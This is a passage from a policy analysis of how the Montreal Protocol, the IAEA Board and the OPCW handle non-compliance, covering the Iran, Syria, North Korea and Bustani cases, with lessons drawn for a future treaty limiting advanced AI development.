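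The two explanations overlap, since the Fund is one reason compliance was cheap for poorer countries. They can be told apart when a breach is profitable or no money is available, and the procedure has a poor record in those cases. The Chinese foam makers had a commercial reason to cheat, and the declared data did not reveal the cheating. North Korea had a plan but no money to carry it out, and cautions did not change its behaviour. Russia is the best evidence for the procedure, because the Committee had influence there even though compliance was expensive, but that influence came from control over money provided by others.

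The Montreal Protocol's use of financial assistance to encourage compliance is an awkward precedent for AI. The states most able to break a limit on advanced AI are among the richest, so an assistance fund would give them little reason to comply. The gains from cheating could also be much larger than the savings from making foam with a banned chemical. Drafters who expect a treaty's obligations to be costly have tended to want stronger enforcement. The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators, for example, gave their climate treaty an enforcement branch.

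The ozone treaty may soon better test how much the money matters. For 2024 to 2026 the parties gave the Fund a record $965 million. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports estimates of the need for 2027 to 2029 ranging from $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier funding, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported after the Kigali meeting. The HFC limits for developing countries tighten over the same years.

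## Having a board of states judge the inspectors' report: the IAEA

Governments accused of breaching the Montreal Protocol usually report the incriminating figures themselves. The IAEA sometimes has to judge a state that hid the evidence. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, uses the Director General's report to decide whether the facts amount to non-compliance and whether to send the case to the UN Security Council. It made the first decision on Iran in June 2025 and the second in September 2026.

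### Article XII.C and paragraph 19

The Board's main power comes from the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty of 1956. Article XII.C sets out a sequence:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy "forthwith" any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
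5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance or ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's membership rights.

The IAEA cannot physically stop a state from misusing nuclear material, so its primary tool, according to UNIDIR, is reporting to other states and the UN.

The Board's other power comes from the 1972 model safeguards agreement for NPT members. Under paragraph 19, the Board may make the same reports if the agency cannot confirm that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Under paragraph 18, the Board can also tell the state to take a particular step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, such as opening a site.

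Paragraph 19 exists because the negotiators doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for a Vienna disarmament centre, that inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb. They are more likely to find hints of weapons work and then have the state refuse to cooperate. Without paragraph 19, a state could protect itself by keeping the evidence incomplete. An AI agreement would probably need a similar rule, since a government would otherwise gain by closing a data centre to inspectors.

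Carlson disputes UNIDIR's view that the word "may" in paragraph 19 leaves reporting to the Board's discretion. He thinks "may" only confirms that the Board has the power to act on strong suspicion, and that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. Because the IAEA's own records are not available, he relies on a history of the negotiations that American participants wrote in 1984 and experts from other countries checked. This history is decent evidence of what the negotiators wanted, but the Board has behaved more as UNIDIR describes.

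### A term without a definition

The Statute refers only to "non-compliance" and the model agreement only to "diversion", and neither defines its term. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives examples, and one example of diversion is the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson objects that, if people treat this as the definition, a state could avoid the charge by never declaring the material. He defines diversion more broadly, as the use of any nuclear material for a forbidden purpose.

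He equates non-compliance with a material breach, which under the Vienna Convention lets other parties suspend a treaty, and says it must be serious enough to deserve the Security Council's attention. The glossary's examples of non-compliance are much broader. If the Board applied them literally, Article XII.C would oblige it to report even careless bookkeeping to the Security Council. Because the term has such a serious consequence, the Board has good reason to use it sparingly.

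Carlson offers some tests for the cases in between. When a state has failed to declare something, the agency should presume that the failure may be part of a plan to divert material, and the state then has to show otherwise. The Board should consider the quantity and quality of the material and whether it fits a plausible path to a weapon. It should find diversion only if diversion is more likely than not, so uncertainty about what the material was for is not enough. A state that refuses outright to cooperate can be non-compliant for that reason alone, whatever it did with the material.

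These are one specialist's proposals, and the IAEA has not adopted them. Carlson accepts that a loose term may help the Board handle complicated cases, but he thinks inconsistency could damage the credibility of safeguards. He recommends that the agency and its members work out a common understanding.

### Eight cases before 2025

By 2020, Directors General had reported eight states to the Board for breaking their safeguards agreements. None of the eight had an additional protocol in force at the time. An additional protocol is a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

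| State | Board's response | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Found non-compliance | 1991 |
| Romania | Noted non-compliance by the former regime, without a resolution | 1992, for information only |
| North Korea | Found non-compliance | 1993 |
| Libya | Concluded that Libya had taken corrective measures | 2004, for information only |
| South Korea | "Serious concern" in 2004, no finding | None |
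| Egypt | "Serious concern" in 2005, no finding | None |
| Iran | Found non-compliance | 2006 |
| Syria | Found non-compliance | 2011 |

Sources differ on how many findings of non-compliance the Board has made. Carlson lists six, including Romania and Libya. UNIDIR counts four and puts Romania and Libya in a separate group of states that had corrected their failures.

The Secretariat has also varied in whether it uses the term "non-compliance". It did so for Iraq, and the Board confirmed its conclusion. The Director General also used the term when he told the Board about Romania, but he did so orally, and the Board's chair only took note. In other cases, according to UNIDIR, the Secretariat avoided the term and left the judgement to the Board. Article XII.C allows both practices, since inspectors "report" non-compliance and the Board "finds" it.

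The full procedure moved fastest in North Korea's case. Inspectors found that the country's first declaration did not match their results on separated plutonium, and gave it several chances in late 1992 to explain. They then asked for a special inspection. When North Korea refused, the Board declared access "essential and urgent", and North Korea refused again. On 1 April 1993 the Board found it non-compliant and referred it to the Security Council in the same resolution. The Director General's report to members cited both the non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify that nothing had been diverted, so the Board had used both of its legal powers.

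South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered these breaches very serious, but it did not make a finding of non-compliance or report either case to the UN Security Council. Carlson argues that this was because neither failure looked like part of a plan to divert material. He points to problems in both countries such as poor training, a regulator without enough independence, and a weak safeguards culture. His explanation is plausible, and if diversion is what matters, a regulator's incompetence is a valid defence.

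Romania is harder to fit into this account. Its new government invited inspectors in and volunteered that researchers under the previous regime had secretly reprocessed nuclear fuel on a laboratory scale in 1985. The Board still reported this to the Security Council, though only for information, whereas it did not report South Korea or Egypt. There may be good technical reasons for the difference, but with no agreed definition of non-compliance, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Board judged the facts or did a favour for a government with friends among its members.

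### The finding against Iran, June 2025

The Board requested some of the evidence on which it judged Iran. Since 2019 the IAEA had been asking Iran to explain traces of processed uranium at places it had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a "comprehensive and updated assessment", including a full account of Iran's cooperation. On 31 May 2025 he delivered the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

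The Board responded on 12 June with a resolution, also called *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In its preamble the Board restated what the Director General had concluded:

- Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.
- These places were part of an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s.
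- The agency could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material, or was still outside safeguards.
- Unless Iran helped to resolve these issues, the agency could not provide assurance that the nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

Most of this concerns facts or the limits of the agency's knowledge. The conclusion about undeclared material comes close to an accusation of breach, because Iran's agreement obliges it to declare all its nuclear material. But it was the Board that declared the breach, finding that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material constituted "non-compliance" in the context of Article XII.C.

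This finding was fairly narrow. It did not cover Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, which the Board noted with concern, or its refusal to hand over early design information on new facilities, which the Board addressed in a separate paragraph. Because the finding was based on failure to cooperate, the Board did not have to show that anyone had diverted nuclear material.

The Board then made two more findings. Under the paragraph 19 rule (Article 19 in Iran's agreement), it found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It also found that the Director General's inability to give assurance raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which obliges the agency to notify the Council of such questions. The Board now had three legal grounds for going to the Council but did not do so that day. It said it would "address the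 timing and content" of its reports, but gave no date. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

### Fifteen months to the referral

The Board could delay its report because Article XII.C sets no deadline. The sponsors of the resolutions, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, explained the delay in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said that in June 2025 Board members shared a strong wish to give Iran time to change course before the matter went to the UN in New York, so the Board "deferred its statutory reporting obligation". It did so again in September 2025 and March 2026. In November 2025 it passed a resolution about the Director General's reporting on Iran, but again did not refer the case.

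Bargaining probably played some part in this too. Once the Board has referred a state, it can no longer threaten to do so, and in June 2025 Washington and Tehran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme.

The extra time was a poor test of whether patience works, because attacks on Iran's nuclear sites began on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding. The agency stopped its verification work and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Rudaw reported that Iran's parliament then approved a bill to suspend cooperation. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency had put at 440.9 kilograms just before the strikes.

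By June 2026, the Board's complaint had grown from traces of old, undeclared material to include a large declared stock that nobody had checked for a year. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a resolution of 10 June, the Board recalled the 2025 finding, regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance, and asked for complete information on Iran's nuclear material and access to check it. It also said it stood ready to address the timing of the report, which again left the referral open.

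The Director General's next report, dated 1 September 2026, described Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". According to the sponsors, Iran had given inspectors no information about its declared facilities and material since June, and no access to any of them. On 9 September the Board adopted resolution GOV/2026/61 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The resolution reaffirmed the earlier findings and asked the Director General to send it, the two earlier resolutions and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). This was Iran's first referral in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

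The three resolutions are easy to confuse. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), for example, dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the Board made that finding a year earlier and only repeated it in 2026.

The sponsors called the referral a "procedural step" that the Statute requires, but their own history of the case weakens that claim. If the Board must report non-compliance, it failed in its duty for fifteen months, with the sponsors' agreement. If it may choose when to report, the duty has little force, because the Board could presumably delay indefinitely. The Board can also find non-compliance and refer it on the same day, as it did in the Iraqi and North Korean cases. Drafters who want a finding to lead promptly to a referral would have to write a deadline into the treaty, and accept that some members might then vote against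 the finding to avoid the referral.

The referral probably changed less than it would have in June 2025. The Security Council's older resolutions on Iran had, in the view of the Western powers, come back into force in autumn 2025, and the Council was already receiving the Director General's reports. Russia and China, which can veto any new measure there, had voted against the referral.

### Iran's objection and the sponsors' answer

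On the day of the vote, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Article XII.C requires "credible and verifiable evidence of a safeguards breach". The Director General had never reported that Iran diverted any material, he said, so the Board had no basis for finding a breach. He added that the Board had ended its consideration of Iran's past activities in December 2015.

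The argument about evidence is weak. Article XII.C applies to non-compliance, of which diversion is only one kind, and the Board based its finding on a failure to cooperate. Paragraph 19 also allows a report when the agency cannot rule out diversion. Closing the file in 2015 does not help Iran much either, because the finding concerns its behavior since 2019. The lack of an agreed definition of non-compliance still leaves Iran room to claim that the Board applied the wrong standard, but it could not take that claim to arbitration, because safeguards agreements exclude disputes over the Board's paragraph 19 findings.

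Najafi also argued that the attacks had made compliance impossible. He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention, which concern impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances. He said the agency had pulled its inspectors out for their safety, and Iran could not now be expected to guarantee that safety. Yet he insisted that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its safeguards obligations, which seems inconsistent with citing two articles that states invoke to end or suspend a treaty.

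The sponsors answered in another joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said the agency had made clear that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented access to the damaged sites, and that nobody can suspend a safeguards agreement "under any circumstances".

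The attacks cannot excuse anything Iran did between 2019 and 12 June 2025, so they do not affect the original finding. They are more relevant to the complaint that Iran failed to put things right afterwards. A government can reasonably hesitate to let foreign inspectors into a bombed plant when the bombing might resume. But danger at a site does not explain why Iran had not told the agency the precise location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran may have feared that the location would become a target, but that fear, though understandable, is not the same as being unable to comply.

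The model agreement also has a provision for roughly this situation, though neither side made much of it. Carlson explains that under paragraph 76(d), a state with good reason to restrict access temporarily, such as a major safety problem, must promptly make other arrangements with the agency so that the agency can still do its work. As of 2022, nobody had invoked it. In June, Iran circulated *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), which did call for a "common understanding" with the agency on how to inspect the damaged plants. The Board could have tested that offer by asking Iran to make such arrangements by a fixed date, and a refusal would have strengthened the Board's case.

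China and Russia joined Iran in calling the 2025 finding "politically motivated" and saying the referral had no legal basis. The sponsors said they were defending the IAEA's authority.

### How a finding ends

Article XII.C contains no procedure for lifting a finding, but the Board ended its finding against Syria on the same day that it referred Iran. Israel had bombed a site in eastern Syria in 2007, and in June 2011 the Board found that Syria had been secretly building a reactor there. Bashar al-Assad's government never fully answered the inspectors' questions, but the new authorities opened the sites after he fell in December 2024. Inspectors saw about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The agency reported that it had resolved all its questions.

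Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia then proposed a resolution to "terminate" the provisions of 2011, and no state objected, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026) reported. As with a finding of breach, the Secretariat dealt with the technical questions and the Board made the decision, this time to withdraw the finding. It had stood for fifteen years and was lifted only after Syria's government changed.

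## Letting the secretariat name the violator: the chemical weapons treaty

While the IAEA was asking Syria about its bombed reactor, the OPCW was trying to find out who had dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns. The reactor had an obvious owner, but in a civil war each side can blame the other for a gas cylinder found in a bombed town. Since 2018 the OPCW's Technical Secretariat has been responsible for identifying the perpetrators, while the member states decide whether a state has broken the treaty. None of the other three regimes asks its staff to identify perpetrators.

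### The ordinary procedure, and how the OPCW avoided it

Three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention set out what should happen when a party is suspected of violating it. Under Article IX, another party can question the suspected state directly or through the Executive Council, which can appoint experts to look into the matter. The questioning party can also demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it. Article VIII requires the Secretariat to tell the Council about any doubt over compliance that it could not resolve with the state itself. The same article lets the Council ask the state to correct the problem, and Article XII lets the Conference suspend the rights of a state that ignores such a request.

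At the end of 1999, almost a third of the declarations that parties owed on joining were still outstanding. Trapp reports that in its early years the OPCW treated such failures as administrative shortcomings and offered technical and legal help, because it feared that the label "non-compliance" would create political animosity. The Council also decided nearly everything by consensus then, so it tended to postpone issues its members disagreed about.

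The two largest stockpiles tested this habit. Russia had declared about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). The treaty gave them until April 2007 to destroy everything and allowed extensions up to 29 April 2012. By the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed 60 per cent and the United States 90 per cent. Libya was also going to be late, because its equipment had broken down and sanctions kept out the parts.

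The parties could have amended the treaty to allow more time, but that would have made the delay normal. They could have turned to Article XII, but a threat of penalties would have put the late states' cooperation at risk. Article XII was also hard to use because the Council had never asked those states to put matters right by a set date. In December 2011 the Conference instead told the late states to finish as early as possible, set a timetable, report regularly and accept visits from the Council. The decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble.

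Iran complained that the Conference should have recognised the breach outright, reported it to the United Nations and fixed a short deadline. Iran had a reasonable point on the text, since the treaty says that destruction may "in no case" take longer than fifteen years. But the quiet approach suited the facts, because the late states had declared their weapons and admitted that they would miss the date, so nobody had to work out who had done what. Syria's government, by contrast, denied using chemical weapons at all.

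### Whether gas was used, and by whom

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments had threatened air strikes, and Russia and the United States agreed on disarmament instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. By 2014 there were new reports of gas attacks.

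The parties could have demanded a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use. The Council had also decided in 2013 that inspectors should visit any Syrian site a party named, and it had kept no power to block such visits. No party used any of these tools. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risk and the damage a failed attempt would do to the tools.

The Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission instead, with the Syrian government's agreement. Its staff could report whether someone had used or probably used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who had done it. The mission got into Syria quickly, but the member states never negotiated its terms of reference. Its work therefore depended on what the Syrian and later the Russian government would accept, and critics found it easier to accuse it of bias.

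In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a second body to name the perpetrators, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, and ordered everyone in Syria to give it full access. The mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State, the jihadist group, for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a renewal of its mandate. Two days later the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed later attempts to extend the mandate, and the mechanism closed in November.

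The OPCW's Executive Council then considered two draft decisions on the last report but adopted neither. Iran and Russia proposed questioning the investigation. Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States proposed holding Syria responsible and listing steps for it to take.

### The Investigation and Identification Team

In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and called for a new way to identify perpetrators. The treaty's parties met in special session that June. They rejected five proposed amendments to the British draft, then adopted it by 82 votes to 24, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

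In its 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, the OPCW told its Secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. The Secretariat must report to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and the Council must still consider cases of non-compliance. Any other party investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the culprit.

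The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work in June 2019. It chooses incidents by their severity, the type of chemical, and how much reliable information already exists. Its members ask governments for documents, interview witnesses, commission laboratory tests, and consult outside specialists who have not worked on the incident before. They cannot compel anyone to help.

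The OPCW (2026) report on Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province, shows the scale of the work. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. It concluded that a Syrian Air Force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital there on 1 October 2016, and that the gas had injured 35 people it identified by name. Chemists examined the corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and the remains of its brass valve to assess whether someone might have staged the scene.

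The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which it says must rest on a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard, but a criminal court would need more to convict. News editors have struggled to convey the standard. The London-based Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat ran the headline *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* in 2021 and *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* in 2023, although the team had applied the same standard both times.

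| Report | Attack | Chemical | Perpetrator identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | Syrian Air Force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian Air Force |

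The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts six incidents the team has attributed to Assad's forces. The finding against Islamic State makes it harder to claim that the team was set up only to blame Assad's government, though Russia and Syria continued to call the team illegal.

The team says it can't make final findings of non-compliance. It distinguishes factual findings, about who did something, from legal findings, about whether the act was wrongful and what follows from it. Because the treaty bans every use of chemical weapons, a factual finding that someone used them leaves the Council little to decide beyond whether to believe the report and how to respond.

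An AI agreement might need a similar team. The company that owns a data centre may not be the one that trained a model there. If inspectors could report only that somebody had exceeded a cap, governments would be left to argue about who it was.

### Did the Conference have the power?

Russia argued in 2018 that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, and that the parties could add that function only by amending the treaty. It also said that attribution was an important element of coercive measures against states, which only the Security Council could take. Ecuador said that any decision that might imply an amendment needed consensus.

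Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the fullest legal case against the 2018 decision in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He accepts that attribution may not fall entirely outside the organisation's purpose, but his main complaint is that the Conference gave the job to the wrong organ. Under the treaty, the Secretariat assists, verifies and advises, and must bring unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council. The decision, he says, sends those questions back to the Secretariat. He adds that verification concerns what weapons a state possesses, whereas attribution concerns its conduct in a war. The International Court of Justice has held that following the voting rules does not bring a decision within an organisation's powers, so a correct vote cannot fix the problem.

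The treaty's text offers a fairly good answer, and Orakhelashvili quotes much of it himself. Under Article VIII the Conference may take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention", and the Secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The claim that verification is only about possession is weaker still. The treaty provides for investigations of alleged use, which Trapp says are meant to establish whether chemical weapons were used and, if possible, where they came from. The 2018 decision follows that wording closely in telling the Secretariat to report information on the weapons' "origin".

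Earlier practice also helps the decision's defenders. In 2002 the Conference relied on the same general clause to dismiss the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani, although the treaty did not expressly authorise this. The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal set the dismissal aside because he had not had a fair hearing. It did not find that the Conference had exceeded its powers, and it described the Conference's competence as broad, as *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts. But a staff dispute is a limited precedent for investigating a state. The arrangement for the late destruction of weapons is arguably a better precedent, because the treaty did not expressly provide for it either and Russia was among the states that benefited.

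The complaint about the Security Council is the weakest. Orakhelashvili concedes that establishing who is liable is not an enforcement action, so the Security Council has no monopoly on it. The United States argued that OPCW staff had already done this work for the joint mechanism, so there was no reason to think they could not do it alone.

Orakhelashvili's argument about access is stronger. The joint mechanism could cite a binding Security Council order, and he doubted that the Secretariat could investigate a state that kept it out. Syria did not cooperate with any of the team's investigations until Assad fell. The team still completed four reports, using samples that the Fact-Finding Mission had collected, satellite images, videos and witnesses outside the government's control. Inspectors investigating a secret AI training run would have no victims or debris to examine.

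Trapp regards the 2018 decision as legally binding, though some members still call it a disguised amendment. The dispute carried over into that autumn's budget vote and helped prevent the treaty's review conference from agreeing on a final document. Drafters of a new treaty could avoid much of this conflict by writing the secretariat's power to identify perpetrators into the original text.

### From Ltamenah to the loss of Syria's vote

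The team's first report concerned three air attacks on Ltamenah, also in Hama province. Al-Bab (2020) quotes its findings on two of them. On 25 March 2017 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital, affecting at least 30 people. Five days later a warplane from Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb, affecting at least 60.

On 9 July 2020, three months after the report, the Executive Council acted on it by 29 votes to 3, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reported. The Council gave Syria 90 days to do the following, according to HSToday:

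- declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah
- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had
- resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration

The Director-General had to report within 100 days on whether Syria had done so, and inspectors were to make twice-yearly visits to the two airbases involved. If Syria failed to comply, the Council would recommend action under Article XII.

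The team had reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons, but the Council treated the use as a fact. It reasoned that this use "by direct implication" established that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole stockpile. The reasoning was sound if the team was right, and it extended a finding about three air raids to the entire disarmament programme. It also made the first demand nearly impossible for Assad's government to meet, because declaring where the weapons came from would have meant admitting to attacks it denied.

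Syria completed none of the three measures. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council, and hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. Syria remained a party to the treaty with all its obligations, and it could still attend meetings and submit documents. According to Newsday, the OPCW had never before imposed such a sanction on a member.

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", and it did not make Assad's government comply. Syria went without its vote for three and a half years and still did not disclose what it was hiding. The OPCW had followed its procedure in order, from fact-finding to demand to penalty, within about a year, much faster than the IAEA moved on Iran. But the treaty's penalties were too mild to sway a government fighting for survival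 with Russia's help.

### Restoring the vote before the conditions were met

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities accepted the OPCW's mandates, including that of the Investigation and Identification Team. From March 2025 they let OPCW teams visit sites, interview former weapons experts and collect documents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in June the government amended the 2013 declaration.

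That was progress, but it did not meet the Conference's condition for lifting the suspension. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back only when the Director-General reported that it had completed all the measures demanded in July 2020. These included resolving every question about its declaration. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised were still open on 29 June 2026.

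The Conference had already found a way around this. In October 2025 the Executive Council adopted a Qatari proposal that encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension if progress continued. On 28 November the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made". The text says it responds to Syria's specific circumstances and creates no precedent.

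This took the decision away from the Secretariat. Under the 2021 terms, the suspension depended on whether the Director-General could certify that Syria had finished. Under the new terms, a body of governments would judge whether Syria had done enough, with no set minimum. The Council could also act without waiting for the Conference's next annual session.

The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a draft from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The same day, the Council approved a plan for verifying the destruction of some of the weapons, along with agreements for inspecting two storage sites.

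There were good reasons to relax the condition. The unanswered questions were about a programme that the previous government had hidden, and the new one might have needed years to answer them all. Keeping Syria without a vote in the meantime would have punished the people who were opening the sites. But the Conference had set a clear test and dropped it when it became inconvenient, and the next suspended state will surely cite Syria, whatever the decision's wording on precedent. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, ended its finding against Syria only after the agency reported that it had resolved all its questions.

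Drafters could avoid the problem by setting two conditions at the start. A state could recover its vote once the secretariat certifies that it is cooperating fully, and its file could stay open until the secretariat has verified its declaration. The OPCW improvised roughly that arrangement, except that governments judged whether the state was cooperating.

Syria has kept cooperating since it got its vote back. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in the country since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were unfilled and that the open questions may involve substantial quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026),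 a report by Syria's state news agency, says that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference in November that a team had just found what it believed to be more equipment from the weapons programme. She said that the aim was still to normalise how the organisation handles Syria's case.

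## Protecting the secretariat from pressure

At the November 2026 conference where Dallafior reported new finds in Syria, she told the OPCW's members that the organization was running out of money. Governments pay for a treaty's secretariat, choose its head, and supply many of its staff and some of its evidence. A government that dislikes an investigation can apply pressure at any of these points. It can also attack the staff's honesty. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran accused the IAEA's head of partiality after the 2025 strikes.

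The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them in their work. This general rule has no penalty attached, so its effect depends on more specific protections.

### Appointing and removing the head

The OPCW's Director-General serves four years and can be reappointed once. The test-ban treaty sets the same limit. The IAEA's head also serves four-year terms, but its Statute sets no maximum, and Hans Blix stayed for sixteen years. A renewable term gives the head a reason to please the governments that will vote on reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that motive, but members would be stuck with a poor choice for longer.

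Governments control the list of candidates too. According to the OPCW's *Note by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2025), Botswana nominated an ambassador for the post in May 2025 and had withdrawn the nomination by September.

None of these three treaties has a procedure for members to dismiss the head of the secretariat before the term ends. The gap mattered in 2002. That February, the United States asked José Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General, to resign. The members had reappointed him by acclamation in May 2000, a year early, for a term running until May 2005.

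The American case against Bustani was about management. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002), the US representative, accused him of ignoring the Executive Council and of worsening a financial crisis that had already forced the OPCW to cut inspections. Mahley also read out a document that he said Bustani had given only to Washington. It offered the deputy's post to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if there was no need for a special conference to remove Bustani. On the same day, Bustani had written to every party's foreign minister that he would give large contributors no special treatment. If Mahley described the document fairly, it badly damages Bustani's claim to independence and shows what a head might offer to keep a job that he could lose at any time.

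The Sun Journal reported another motive. A former deputy of John Bolton, then a US undersecretary of state, said Bolton felt that Bustani "had to go", particularly because Bustani was trying to send chemical inspectors to Baghdad. Their inspections might have weakened the American argument for invading Iraq.

The United States first sought a vote of no confidence in the Director-General from the Executive Council. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all members, and only 17 voted for it, with 5 against and 18 abstaining. Washington then asked for a special session of the Conference, which any party can obtain with the support of one-third of the members, according to the treaty text in Lewik's *The Conference of the States Parties*. The American draft arrived on 18 April, three days before the session opened, and did not clearly state the conditions of the Director-General's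 removal, according to a note from the OPCW (2002).

The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records that the Conference dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed only two-thirds of the yes and no votes, whereas under the Council's rule it would have needed 97 of the 145 parties. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) called the dismissal "one of the most traumatic episodes in arms control history". According to an OPCW press release (2002), the Conference's chairman thanked Bustani for making the OPCW one of the foremost disarmament organisations.

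Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that he was not a staff member and that his removal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. In *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), the tribunal rejected both arguments and set the dismissal aside. It called the Conference's reasons "extremely vague" and said that letting members dismiss a head at their complete discretion would be an "unacceptable violation" of the principles on which international organisations work, because it would expose officials to political pressure.

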